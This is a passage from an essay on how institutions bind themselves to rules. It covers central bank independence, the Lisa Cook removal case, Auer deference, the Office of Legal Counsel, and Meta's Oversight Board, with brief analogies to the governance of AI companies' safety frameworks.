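A fixed promise of zero inflation isn't always best, because surprise inflation is worth more in some years than in others, for example when a war makes revenue urgent. Suppose *b* is 1 in ordinary years and 3 in emergencies, each is equally likely, and people agree their wages before they know which kind of year it will be. The best rule is then 2 per cent inflation in emergencies and 2 per cent deflation (falling prices) in ordinary years. People correctly expect zero inflation on average. The average loss is −1, which is better than the 0 under a strict promise of zero inflation.

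Barro and Gordon say that under such a rule the government has to "bite the bullet" in ordinary years and accept a recession to earn the trust it uses in emergencies. The recession gives it a strong reason to claim that an ordinary year is an emergency. Its loss is 3 if it follows the rule in an ordinary year, but −1 if it falsely declares an emergency and produces 2 per cent inflation.

So an escape clause works well only if other people can tell whether there is an emergency. Kenneth Rogoff discussed this problem in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a December 1986 conference paper. He thought nobody could write a law that anticipated every kind of shock. A vague clause for unforeseen events invites abuse, as Charles I showed when he alone decided whether the kingdom was in danger. But if a law lists too many contingencies, only the government will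 find it worthwhile to follow all the relevant information, so outsiders will not know whether the government has complied. Rogoff thought this might explain why so many economists favour simple monetary rules even though complicated ones look better in theory.

### A banker who dislikes inflation more

Rogoff had already suggested a different remedy in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), which argues that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does.

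In the example, society's *a* is 0.5. Suppose the government hands monetary policy to a banker whose *a* is 2. She also raises inflation until any more would do more harm than good, but by her standards that happens at 2/2, or 1 per cent. People who know her views expect 1 per cent and get it. Measured by society's preferences, the loss is 0.25 instead of 4. Nobody has to trust her promises, because she would choose 1 per cent anyway.

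A banker who cares only about inflation will do nothing to help in an emergency, so the best banker is strict but not as strict as possible. If *b* again varies between 1 and 3, the best banker in this example has an *a* of 2.5 and produces an average loss of −0.2, compared with 0 for one who always insists on zero inflation. In Rogoff's own model, too, the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, and appointing her makes employment vary more when the economy suffers a large shock.

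Later economists looked for ways to avoid this drawback. Lars Svensson, in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, showed that under some conditions a government could do so by giving an ordinary banker an inflation target below the rate it wanted. In the example, a banker who shared society's views but had a target of −4 per cent would overshoot it by four points and deliver zero. New Zealand gave the governor of its central bank a contract that specified a range for inflation.

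### Whether delegation only moves the problem

All these remedies assume that the government leaves the banker alone. Bennett McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the reason for breaking a promise. Once people have agreed wages on the assumption of 1 per cent inflation, a government with an *a* of 0.5 could dismiss Rogoff's banker and choose 4 per cent, reducing its loss from 0.25 to −2. If people foresee this, they will expect 4 per cent from the start, and the appointment achieves nothing. Hobbes's argument from revision therefore applies to the decision to delegate as well.

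Governments have taken back power they gave to central banks. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) recounts how Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816, with 20 of its 25 directors answerable only to private shareholders. President Andrew Jackson disliked a bank he could not control, and in 1832 he vetoed a bill to extend its charter. He easily won re-election. Congress did not create another central bank until 1913, after a series of financial panics.

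Rogoff had considered a similar objection, that a central bank is a "mere veil" because the government will override it whenever the two disagree. He took the objection seriously, but his reply is persuasive. Surprise inflation helps the government only until people can adjust their wages and contracts. If people renegotiate every year and changing the central bank's charter takes two years, they will see the change coming and adjust first, so the government gains nothing from it. Delegation can therefore work even if the government can revoke it, as long as revoking it is slow. In the United States, a bill to do this needs committee hearings and debate, and creditors who would lose from inflation have a strong reason to delay it.

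The same reasoning suggests that any delay in amending a safety framework should give the people who rely on the framework time to respond before the change takes effect. California's SB 53 does not ensure this, because it lets a company publish a material change up to 30 days after making it.

Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, developed this reply to McCallum. They argue that political institutions can make renegotiating a delegation slow, difficult or impossible, and that some do this much better than others. Their example of credible delegation is the European Central Bank. A treaty guarantees its independence, and every member state of the European Union must agree to any change in the treaty, so a single government can take the power back only by leaving the Union.

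A government may also hold back because it would have to overrule the bank in public. Australia's government can override the central bank but must do so openly in parliament. No government had used this power when John Q (2011) discussed it in *Inflation targets and central bank independence*. The arrangement depends on reputation, since only the likely reaction stops the government from acting. Rogoff thought that even constitutions might ultimately rest on people's fear of what would follow if someone discarded them.

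Another explanation is that governments respect a central bank's independence when they don't need its money. Wood (2006) reaches this conclusion by comparing the Bank of England Act of 1998 with the Act of 1833. From the Bank's foundation until 1815, Britain was constantly at war or preparing for war, and the government relied on the Bank for loans. If Wood is right, a long record of independence in quiet times is weak evidence of what will happen in a crisis.

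McCallum supports independent central banks, although he argued in 1995 that a central bank can avoid the inflationary policy in Barro and Gordon's model even if nothing forces it to. In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (2010), he offers a simpler reason for independence. When a central bank cuts interest rates, output and jobs begin to rise within two or three months, but inflation arrives only after a year or two. An impatient policymaker will therefore cut too often. Officials insulated from daily politics can be more patient, so in the model, giving them the decision means giving it to someone with a higher δ. Rogoff suggested long terms of office for the same purpose.

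### Whether independent central banks have lower inflation

In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries using data from 1955 to 1988. They scored each central bank's independence mainly on legal rules, such as who appointed the governor and whether the bank had to finance the government's deficit. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent a year in West Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8 per cent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so the lower inflation did not seem to have harmed either.

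The correlation is striking, but the sample is small, and something else could have caused both the independence and the low inflation. Many West Germans hated inflation because of what it had done in the 1920s, and would probably have punished any government that allowed it. Adam Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that banks and other financial firms, which lose when inflation erodes what people owe them, caused both. Where these firms were politically powerful, he argued, they obtained an independent central bank and then protected it. Once he controlled for their political strength, legal independence no longer helped to predict inflation. Stasavage explains English government debt after 1688 in much the same way, with the moneyed interest in place of Posen's financial firms.

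Posen's evidence also has weaknesses, because he had to measure the political power of finance indirectly. He used features of a country such as its federal structure and the kinds of business its banks could do, and these could affect inflation in other ways. But he explains who will object when a government tries to take back control, which McCallum's critics leave open.

The law is also a poor guide to how much independence a central bank has in practice. Alex Cukierman found in 1992 that the relationship between legal independence and low inflation disappeared when he added developing countries to the industrial ones. He and his colleagues therefore counted how often countries replaced their central bank governors. In Argentina, a governor lasted about a year on average between 1950 and 1989, regardless of the statute. Developing countries that replaced governors more often tended to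 have higher inflation, probably in part because governments also dismiss governors over high inflation. *The Myth of Central Bank Independence*, published by the Mercatus Center, a US research institute, concludes that legal independence is a poor predictor of policy outcomes and that the priority a society gives to stable prices may matter more.

Britain offers a cleaner test because its government surprised investors. On 6 May 1997, five days after winning an election, the Labour government announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Investors' expectations of long-term inflation fell by roughly half a percentage point, judging by a comparison of ordinary government bonds with bonds that compensate for inflation. Investors evidently took the change seriously, although Parliament had not yet passed the law and could later repeal it.

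But they may have been reacting to more than the delegation. The government raised interest rates by a quarter of a point on the same day. Giving up a power that politicians usually enjoy also revealed that it cared more about inflation than investors had assumed a Labour government would. Like the share prices of 1701, the market's reaction shows only what investors expected.

Turkey shows what can happen when a government dismisses its central bank governors but leaves most of the law on the bank's independence in place. A 2001 law made the central bank independent and gave the governor a five-year term. In 2018 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, gained the power to appoint and dismiss the governor by decree. He dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. He dismissed the third, Naci Ağbal, two days after Ağbal raised the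 main interest rate from 17 to 19 per cent. When markets next opened, the Turkish lira fell by as much as 15 per cent.

Ağbal's successor cut the rate to 14 per cent by the end of 2021 and later cut it further, even though inflation was rising. Official inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022. High energy prices contributed, but few countries had comparable inflation. Formally, the central bank still chose its own policy, as the statute provided. Erdoğan did not need to interpret the statute or give the bank an order, because each new governor knew why the last one had been dismissed.

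### How a central bank differs from a court

A central bank and a court can both be independent of the government, but they do different jobs. The government gives a central bank a mandate, such as keeping inflation near 2 per cent, and the bank decides how to meet it. The bank acts on its own initiative and has to forecast the economy. A court waits until someone brings a case, then decides whether another party's past actions complied with a rule.

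An AI company could use either arrangement. Under delegation, an outside body would examine a model and decide whether to release it. Under adjudication, the company would decide, and the outside body would rule on whether the decision complied with the safety framework. Adjudication needs a rule clear enough to tell whether the company has broken it. Delegation is more useful when nobody can write such a rule in advance, which is often the case with new AI models. However, it requires the company to give up much more control.

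The two jobs also call for different people. A judge should have no stake in the result and no fixed preference about it, whereas Rogoff's banker gets the job because of her strong, publicly known preference. By the same logic, someone who decides whether to release AI models should perhaps be more cautious than the company or even the public. But the company could fairly object if that person also judged whether it had broken its rules.

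Delegation does not remove self-interpretation either. Congress told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to pursue maximum employment and stable prices but did not define them. In 2012 the Fed decided that stable prices meant 2 per cent inflation. In 2020 it announced that it would aim for inflation moderately above 2 per cent after periods below it, and in 2025 it dropped that approach. The Fed therefore writes and interprets its own target. In Britain the Treasury sets the target, and the governor of the Bank of England must write a public letter explaining why whenever inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. McCallum similarly wants Congress to choose a price index and tell the Fed to keep it roughly constant.

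### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

Central bankers may still need courts to protect them from dismissal. The Fed's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". No president had tried to remove one until August 2025, when Donald Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook. A federal housing official had accused her of making false statements in mortgage applications she filed before joining the Fed. Cook denied it and sued.

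The Trump administration argued that the law let the president alone decide what counted as cause. That would have let him dismiss any governor by calling his reason a cause, much as a company can release any model by calling its risk "acceptable". On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. It held that the courts must interpret "cause" and that the Fed's history calls for a substantial threshold. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that the government's arguments would turn the protection "into at-will employment". The Court reasoned that governors would think about their jobs when they voted if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for dismissal.

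The Court ruled that Trump had to tell Cook what the evidence against her was and give her a chance to respond before deciding whether to remove her. It left her in office while the case continued, and did not decide whether the accusations were true or would justify her removal.

On the same day, the Court allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, with the Fed as the one important exception (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). The Court based that exception on a tradition of independent central banking dating to the country's founding. A new federal agency for AI would have no such history, so Congress probably could not protect its leaders by copying the law that protects the Fed's governors.

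Trump's administration had also pressured Jerome Powell, then Fed chair, by opening a criminal investigation into the cost of renovating the Fed's buildings. According to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026), the Justice Department dropped the investigation after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's nominee to succeed Powell. Powell then apparently decided to stay on as an ordinary governor, which denied Trump another seat to fill.

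Trump's new Fed chair, Kevin Warsh, took over in May, but the Fed raised interest rates in September. One analyst, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*, thought Trump blamed the other board members for leaving Warsh little choice. Choosing the chair had not given Trump the policy he wanted, which made the power to dismiss other governors more valuable to him.

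In October Trump set up a committee to investigate Cook and advise him on whether there was cause to remove her. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) lists its three members, who all hold posts in his administration. One is his economic adviser, Kevin Hassett. The White House planned a closed four-hour hearing on 5 November. It moved the hearing to 14 December after Cook's lawyers said she could not attend before the Fed's meeting on 8 and 9 December, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Ông Trump tiếp tục gây sức ép, Thống đốc Fed Lisa Cook* (2026), a Vietnamese report that cites the New York Times.

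Both sides asked the judge in early November to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026). Cook's lawyer later wrote that Cook would not attend the hearing unless the administration met certain conditions, Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) reported. The Supreme Court had required some chance to respond but not a full trial, and Trump chose the people who would hear her response. If he dismisses her again, the courts can still decide whether the hearing was adequate and whether the accusations amount to cause.

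## The US executive as interpreter of its own rules

Congress wrote the law that protects Lisa Cook, but federal agencies write much of the law they apply. Congress often passes statutes in general terms, and an agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency fills in the details with regulations, usually after publishing a draft and inviting comments. The agency can amend these regulations later, and it has to interpret them whenever it applies them. American courts have long held agencies to their own regulations, but for decades they let agencies decide what unclear regulations meant.

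### Regulations bind until someone repeals them

The leading case concerned Joseph Accardi, an immigrant who admitted that the government could deport him but asked it to suspend the deportation. The attorney general had issued a regulation that left such decisions to the Board of Immigration Appeals, whose members he chose. In 1952, he circulated a confidential list of "unsavory characters" that included Accardi, and the Board then rejected Accardi's request. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the attorney general could not bypass the Board or dictate its decisions while his regulation remained in force, though he could have repealed it and decided the cases himself.

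Accardi won only a hearing on whether the Board had decided freely. The trial judge found that it had, and in 1955 the U.S. Supreme Court accepted this finding, so Accardi lost. The Accardi principle, as lawyers now call it, can require that the right official make a decision, but it is hard to prove that someone pressured that official.

The principle gave more help to John Service, a diplomat whom the secretary of state dismissed in 1951 over doubts about his loyalty. Congress had given the secretary absolute discretion to dismiss diplomats, but the department's regulations allowed a dismissal like this one only after the secretary had considered the complete file, which he had not tried to do. In 1957 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled the dismissal invalid.

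The Watergate scandal tested the principle against a president. In 1973 the Senate Judiciary Committee would not confirm Elliot Richardson as attorney general unless he appointed a special prosecutor. Richardson negotiated the prosecutor's terms with the committee and issued them as a regulation, according to Lawfare's *Could Trump Remove Special Counsel Robert Mueller*. The regulation protected the prosecutor, Archibald Cox, from dismissal except for "extraordinary improprieties". When Cox insisted on getting tapes of President Richard Nixon's conversations, Nixon ordered him fired. Richardson resigned rather than carry out the order, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, fired Cox.

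Bork repealed the regulation three days after dismissing Cox. In *Nader v. Bork* (1973), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the dismissal was illegal, though it did not reinstate Cox. The judge reasoned that the regulation had been in force at the time and that nobody claimed Cox had done anything extraordinarily improper. He also called the repeal a ruse, because Bork had issued an almost identical regulation for a new prosecutor within three weeks.

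The new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, also demanded tapes. Nixon's lawyers argued that this was a dispute within the executive branch and so not a matter for judges. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *United States v. Nixon*, decided in July 1974. The regulation gave Jaworski explicit power to challenge the president's claims of secrecy. The attorney general could have revoked it but had not, and until he did, it bound the whole executive branch. Nixon handed over the tapes and resigned just over two weeks after the decision.

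Nixon's attorney general could repeal the regulation at any time, so Hobbes would have said that Nixon was already free of it. But the dismissal of Cox had led to calls for impeachment, and a second attempt to remove the prosecutor might have ended Nixon's presidency sooner. The courts prevented him from breaking the rule while it was in force, and Congress and the public made it dangerous for him to repeal it.

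### Why agencies limit themselves

Agencies often adopt rules that no law requires. Magill (2009), in *Agency Self-Regulation*, gives the example of the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which publish guidelines on how they will judge mergers. The Federal Communications Commission also reviewed mergers but had issued no such guidelines. Justice Department policy also keeps prosecutors from bringing a case over conduct that a state has already prosecuted, although the Constitution allows such cases.

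An agency's most obvious reason for making rules is to control its staff, since its head cannot personally make thousands of decisions a month. Rules also help people outside the agency to plan. An official may also use them to make a policy harder for a successor to reverse, or to resist political pressure. If a regulation grants a licence to everyone who meets certain conditions, the official can tell a president or a member of Congress who wants a favour that the law does not allow it.

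An agency can even open its decisions to court review by issuing rules about how it will make them. American courts normally treat the recognition of an Indian tribe as a political question and leave it to the executive. But because the Interior Department had issued regulations listing its criteria, a federal appeals court held that it could review the department's refusal to recognise a group called the Miami Nation.

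The agency also chooses how firmly to bind itself. A regulation that it adopts through the full public procedure will normally bind it, but courts are less predictable about whether memos and guidebooks do. Courts also excuse breaches of housekeeping rules when the breach does nobody substantial harm. The agency can always change its regulations, but it has to go through the procedure again and give a court good reasons for the change, based on the evidence it had when it decided. Magill points out that courts normally ask much less of a legislature.

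### Why courts deferred to the author's reading

A US agency needs time and a public explanation to repeal a regulation, but it may need only a letter to reinterpret one. For most of the period since 1945, courts usually accepted the agency's new reading.

US courts began deferring to agencies' interpretations of their own regulations in a case about wartime price controls. The government had frozen prices at the highest level each seller charged in March 1942. Seminole Rock had delivered crushed stone that month at 60 cents a ton, and had also agreed a higher price with another customer for later delivery. The price control agency decided that only the March deliveries counted, so the limit was 60 cents. In 1945 the Supreme Court sided with the agency, and added that courts should follow an agency's interpretation of its own regulation unless it is "plainly erroneous or inconsistent with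 the regulation". The Court applied the same test to overtime pay for police officers in *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), and lawyers now call the practice Auer deference.

The practical argument for deferring to an agency's reading of its own regulation was that no regulation covers every case, and the agency would get little done if it had to consult the public before settling each small ambiguity. The officials who wrote the regulation may also know best what they meant.

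But agencies could use the same freedom to make large changes. Walters (2019), in *The Self-Delegation False Alarm*, gives an example from the Department of Education. Its regulations allowed schools to provide separate toilets for each sex and did not mention transgender students. The department later said in an opinion letter that schools must treat these students according to their gender identity, and in 2016 a federal appeals court deferred to that reading. A new administration withdrew the department's guidance the following year, so the government had changed its position on a divisive question twice without altering the regulation.

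John Manning, a law professor, made the main argument against deference in a 1996 article, *Constitutional Structure and Judicial Deference to Agency Interpretations of Agency Rules*. Congress loses control when it passes a vague statute, because somebody else will decide what the statute means, but an agency that writes a vague regulation keeps control, because it interprets the regulation itself and the courts defer to its reading. The agency can later choose whichever meaning suits it, without a public procedure, and people who must obey the regulation cannot tell in advance what it requires. Manning thought this violated the separation of powers that Madison and Hamilton defended. He proposed that judges follow an agency's reading only as far as its reasons persuaded them.

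Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the Court's opinion in Auer, later came to agree with Manning. Sunstein and Vermeule replied that the constitutional objection would rule out too much, because American agencies routinely combine powers to write, apply and interpret rules. They also doubted that agencies often left regulations vague on purpose.

### Whether agencies wrote vaguer rules

If deference rewards vagueness, as Manning argued, regulations should have become vaguer after the Supreme Court clearly endorsed deference in 1997. Nobody had tested this prediction before Walters, who collected 1,218 regulations that 28 federal bodies issued between 1982 and 2016. All were "economically significant", which generally means an effect of at least $100 million a year. He used a computer to measure the vagueness of the text in four ways, and twelve human readers checked the measures on sample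 sentences.

| Measure | What a higher score means | Average before Auer | Average after Auer | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal vagueness | More words like "reasonable" and "appropriate" | 0.277 | 0.241 | Yes, less vague |
| Laxity | More words like "may", fewer like "must" | −0.603 | −0.462 | Yes, more vague |
| Cognitive complexity | More qualifications and competing considerations | −0.208 | 0.105 | No |
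| Polysemy | More general words, such as "food" instead of "orange" | 4.63 | 4.40 | Yes, less vague |

Of the four measures, only average laxity changed as Manning's argument predicts, but comparing averages can mislead if a measure was already rising or falling. Walters therefore estimated the trend before 1997 and checked whether it changed afterwards. In his simplest model, which allows for differences between departments, laxity had been rising by 0.026 a year. After Auer the trend dropped by 0.040, so laxity began to fall by about 0.014 a year. Average laxity was still higher after 1997 because the decline started from a higher level. None of the other three trends changed significantly.

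He also checked whether agencies wrote more vaguely after winning cases because of Auer. Agencies with higher win rates did use more general words two years later, but the other measures showed no such effect. With so many tests, one such result could easily be due to chance.

The study is good evidence against a large, general shift towards vague drafting, but it does not rule out smaller effects. Walters acknowledges that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none. Auer restated a test from 1945, so any agencies that exploited deference might have learned to do so long before his data begin. The sample also leaves out independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, because the White House did not review their regulations. Finally, counting words cannot detect when an agency deliberately leaves something out of a rule. The dispute over school toilets arose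 from what the rule omitted, even though its wording was clear about what it covered.

Bonett, in *Testing the Effects of Auer Deference*, objects that averages can hide opposite trends, even within one agency. If an agency wrote vaguer rules on every subject but also began to regulate more technical subjects, where rules are fairly precise, the average vagueness of its rules could stay the same or even fall. Walters partly allows for this by comparing each regulation with its preamble, the explanation that the agency publishes alongside it, since a vague subject should make both texts vague.

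Walters offers a plausible explanation for his results. Officials do not know who will interpret a regulation in ten years, and it may be an administration that opposes their goals. If they care about a policy, they have good reason to write it clearly now. Courts also demand detailed reasons for new regulations, and it is hard to justify a rule in detail while leaving its content vague.

The Supreme Court reconsidered Auer in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the case of a Vietnam veteran who wanted disability benefits backdated. Five of the nine justices voted to keep the doctrine but narrowed it. A judge must now try every ordinary method of interpretation before finding a regulation ambiguous. Even then, the judge may defer to the agency's reading only if it is reasonable, represents the agency's official position, draws on its expertise and reflects its considered judgment. The agency must not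 have adopted the reading for convenience in a lawsuit, and the reading must not unfairly surprise people. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four justices on this point, found almost no evidence that agencies write vague rules to gain power.

Agencies still interpret their own regulations, and most people follow the agency's reading because suing is expensive. But an agency can no longer count on winning in court just because its reading is possible. In 2024 the Supreme Court went further for statutes and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

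### The Office of Legal Counsel

Many legal questions inside the executive never reach a judge, either because they concern a secret programme or because nobody affected can sue. The Office of Legal Counsel, a small group of lawyers in the Justice Department, answers the most important ones. Its head is a political appointee whom the president can dismiss at any time. By long custom, officials treat the office's opinions as binding, and the Justice Department is very unlikely to prosecute someone who acts on one. The office often interprets statutes that Congress passed to restrain the executive, so in practice the executive decides what those statutes mean.

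The office's best-known opinion is from August 2002, when the CIA wanted to know how harshly it could interrogate suspected terrorists. A federal statute makes it a crime to inflict "severe" pain or suffering under official authority outside the United States. The office concluded that physical pain was severe only if comparable to the pain of organ failure or death. It took this standard from statutes about health benefits, which mention severe pain as a possible sign of a medical emergency. It also argued that Congress could not apply the statute to interrogations the president ordered as commander in chief. In a second, secret opinion on the same day, it approved specific techniques, including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning.

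The first memorandum leaked to the press in June 2004. Jack Goldsmith, who had taken over the office the previous autumn and thought the reasoning deeply flawed, withdrew it that month. He lacked the job security that Hamilton wanted judges to have so that they could decide freely. In his memoir, *The Terror Presidency* (2007), he explains that he resigned at the same time partly to make it hard for the White House to reverse his decision.

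In December 2004 the office published a new opinion that rejected the old definition of severe pain. In a footnote, the office added that the techniques it had approved earlier would still be lawful under the new standard, and in 2005 it secretly approved waterboarding again. The leak had forced the office to change its public reasoning, but not its conclusions. President Barack Obama told officials in January 2009 to stop relying on these opinions. The Justice Department's ethics office found that the two lawyers mainly responsible for writing the 2002 memorandum had committed professional misconduct, but a senior official overruled that finding in 2010 and decided that they had only shown poor judgment.

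### Whether an inside interpreter can restrain a president

Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, argues in *The Decline and Fall of the American Republic* (2010) that the interrogation opinions were a predictable result of the office's design. The office hears no opposing side, can keep its opinions secret, and is led by people who owe their jobs to the president whose plans they judge. Ackerman proposes giving the office's work to a tribunal inside the executive whose members would serve long, staggered terms and hear arguments from both sides.

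Trevor Morrison, a law professor who had worked in the office, thinks Ackerman treats a scandal as if it were normal practice. For *Stare Decisis in the Office of Legal Counsel* (2010), he studied how the office treated its own precedents in its published opinions from 1977 to Obama's first year as president. He found that it departed from them in only a small minority of its opinions. An office that merely told each president what he wanted to hear would presumably have reversed itself much more often, since the presidency changed parties several times in those years.

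The count covers only published opinions. The office had kept the interrogation opinions secret, and secret opinions are likely to contain the worst reasoning. Following precedent is also less of a virtue if the precedents already favour the president. Agencies that expect an unwelcome answer may not ask for an opinion. Even so, a president who inherits opinions from the other party must follow or reverse many of them, and a published reversal attracts attention. In May 2025, for example, the office rejected an attorney general's opinion from 1938 and concluded that a president may abolish national monuments that earlier presidents created.

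Goldsmith's defence draws on his own experience. In March 2004 he concluded that part of a secret surveillance programme was unlawful, and the acting attorney general refused to approve it. President George W. Bush renewed the programme anyway, but changed it after several senior officials, including the head of the FBI, prepared to resign. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), Goldsmith argues that government lawyers, inspectors general, journalists and courts together restrained presidents after 2001 more than critics believed.

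He is probably right that lawyers inside the executive can restrain a president, but in this case it took the threat of mass resignation. A president who disagrees with the office can also seek another lawyer's opinion. In 2011 American forces were bombing Libya, and a 1973 law requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. The head of the Office of Legal Counsel reportedly thought the law applied. Obama preferred the view of the White House counsel and the State Department's legal adviser, who argued that the operation was too limited to count as hostilities, and the bombing continued. Ackerman's tribunal would have made it harder to choose the more favorable opinion, but a determined president might have ignored the tribunal too, and a court was unlikely to hear the case.

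### Executive Order 14215

On 18 February 2025, President Trump signed an order giving himself and the attorney general final authority over legal questions within the executive branch. Under the order, their legal opinions are "controlling" for everyone who works there (White House, 2025). Staff may not present a different interpretation as the government's position in a regulation, guidance or a lawsuit without permission from the president or written permission from the attorney general.

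Most government departments already accepted the attorney general's opinions, so the order matters most for independent agencies, whose leaders Congress had tried to protect from dismissal. These agencies had sometimes disagreed publicly with the Justice Department. In 2005, for example, the Federal Trade Commission asked the Supreme Court to hear its case against a settlement between drug companies, and the following year the Justice Department urged the Court not to take it. The order also requires independent agencies to send draft regulations to the White House for review. It exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Issues Executive Order Asserting Greater Control Over Independent Agencies* (2025).

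Trump's justification is that officials with vast executive power must answer to the people's elected president (Federal Register, 2025). This argument has some merit, because people cannot tell what the government requires of them when agencies read the same statute differently, and voters can punish a president but not a commissioner. But courts and Congress could also learn from an agency's public disagreement that a legal position was open to doubt, and they lose that warning if every official has to defend the same reading.

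The order does not bind judges, who can still reject the president's interpretation. Kisor may make that interpretation harder to defend, since a reading that the White House imposes on an agency is less likely to reflect the agency's expertise. The order is also in tension with the Accardi principle. Courts have said that when a regulation leaves a decision to a particular official's judgment, the official's superiors must change the regulation before they can dictate the result.

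The Democratic Party's national committees sued ten days after Trump signed the order. They argued that it would let him decide how the Federal Election Commission, which regulates both his party and theirs, interprets campaign finance law. In June 2025 a federal judge dismissed the case because they had not shown that the White House had told the commission how to read the law, but he left them free to return to court if it did.

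At that point, the commissioners of many independent agencies could still argue that the president had no right to dismiss them for disobeying the order. The Supreme Court removed most of their protection from dismissal in a June 2026 ruling.

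## Meta's Oversight Board: an external interpreter created by the company

In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, set up the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who interpret the company's rules to decide disputes over Facebook and Instagram posts. Mark Zuckerberg cannot dismiss the Board's members, and Meta has generally obeyed their rulings, but the company can still rewrite the rules they interpret.

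### Members, trustees and money

Facebook chose four co-chairs, who then helped it choose 16 more members, according to Facebook's *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020). Under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), a committee of the Board now selects new members. Meta and the public can suggest candidates, and trustees formally appoint them. Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years. The trustees can remove a member early only for breaking a code of conduct and never because of a decision about content, a protection Coke did not have when James I dismissed him.

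Meta has more control over the trustees, whom it appoints. The trust agreement, reprinted in the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), also lets Meta direct a trustee to resign around the end of a term, with or without cause. Trustees earn at least $200,000 a year. If Meta disliked the Board's decisions, it could gradually replace the people who approve new members and the Board's budget. But the agreement makes trustees responsible for protecting the members' independent judgment, so new trustees could not openly punish the Board.

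Meta funds the Board through the trust and cannot take back money it has given. If the trust closes, any remaining money goes to organisations that protect free expression. Meta therefore cannot immediately cut off the Board's funding after an unwelcome ruling, but it has no general duty to give more and can reject a recommendation for extra funding in its "sole and absolute discretion".

### Which decisions bind Meta

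The Board can order Meta to remove a post or put it back, and Meta has seven days to comply. The charter and the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) leave Meta much more freedom over everything else.

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Should a particular post stay up? | The Board, whose ruling binds Meta unless compliance could break the law |
| Should identical posts get the same treatment? | Meta, which judges whether it has the technical and operational capacity |
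| What should the content rules say? | Meta, which must respond publicly to the Board's recommendations within 60 days |
| Which services and kinds of content can the Board review? | Meta, with the trustees' consent, but it also needs two-thirds of the Board to remove an existing power |
| Should the charter change? | Meta, a majority of the Board and a majority of the trustees must all agree |
| Will the Board get more money? | Meta |

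These limits on amendment are stronger than anything in a typical AI safety framework, because Meta needs other people's consent to weaken the Board. But they protect the Board's powers, not the content rules, which Meta can change alone. The trust agreement is also slightly weaker than the charter, which makes rulings on posts "binding". In the trust agreement, Meta commits only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" those rulings.

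### The suspension of Donald Trump

On 6 January 2021, while a mob was attacking the US Capitol, Trump posted a video and then a written message. He told the rioters to go home, but he also told them "We love you" and repeated his false claim that the election had been stolen. Facebook removed both posts and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely, and two weeks later it asked the Board whether the indefinite suspension was right. Ordinary users could appeal to the Board about individual posts but not about a suspended account, so the Board could review Trump's suspension only because Facebook chose to refer it.

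In May 2021 the Board published its decision, *Former President Trump's suspension*. It agreed that Trump had broken the rule against praising people engaged in violence, and that Facebook was justified in suspending him. But it rejected the indefinite suspension because that penalty was not in Facebook's rules and the company had given no criteria for ending it. Facebook's normal penalties were to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed time or disable it permanently. The Board accused Facebook of trying to avoid its responsibilities by imposing a "vague, standardless penalty" and then asking the Board to resolve the case. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty consistent with its rules.

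This reasoning resembles the Accardi principle, which requires American agencies to follow their own regulations until they change them. Without the Board, Facebook could have interpreted "suspension" to include an indefinite one, and nobody could have overruled it.

Hendrix (2021), in *Facebook Oversight Board punts ultimate Trump decision back to Facebook*, pointed out that the Board had not ruled definitively. The Board had a reasonable argument for this, since inventing a penalty would have meant writing a rule itself. But this allowed Facebook to write the rule after the event. In June 2021 Facebook announced new penalties for public figures during civil unrest, with a maximum suspension of two years, and gave Trump the maximum. It restored his accounts in early 2023. The ruling led to a published rule that users could hold Facebook to in later cases, but Facebook set its severity when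 it already knew whom it would punish.

The case also showed how much the Board depends on Meta for information. The Board asked Facebook 46 questions, and the company refused to answer seven and only partly answered two more. The Board asked, for example, whether the design of Facebook's news feed had made Trump's posts more visible, and whether politicians had contacted the company about his suspension. Under the bylaws, Meta can refuse a request if it determines that the Board does not reasonably need the information.

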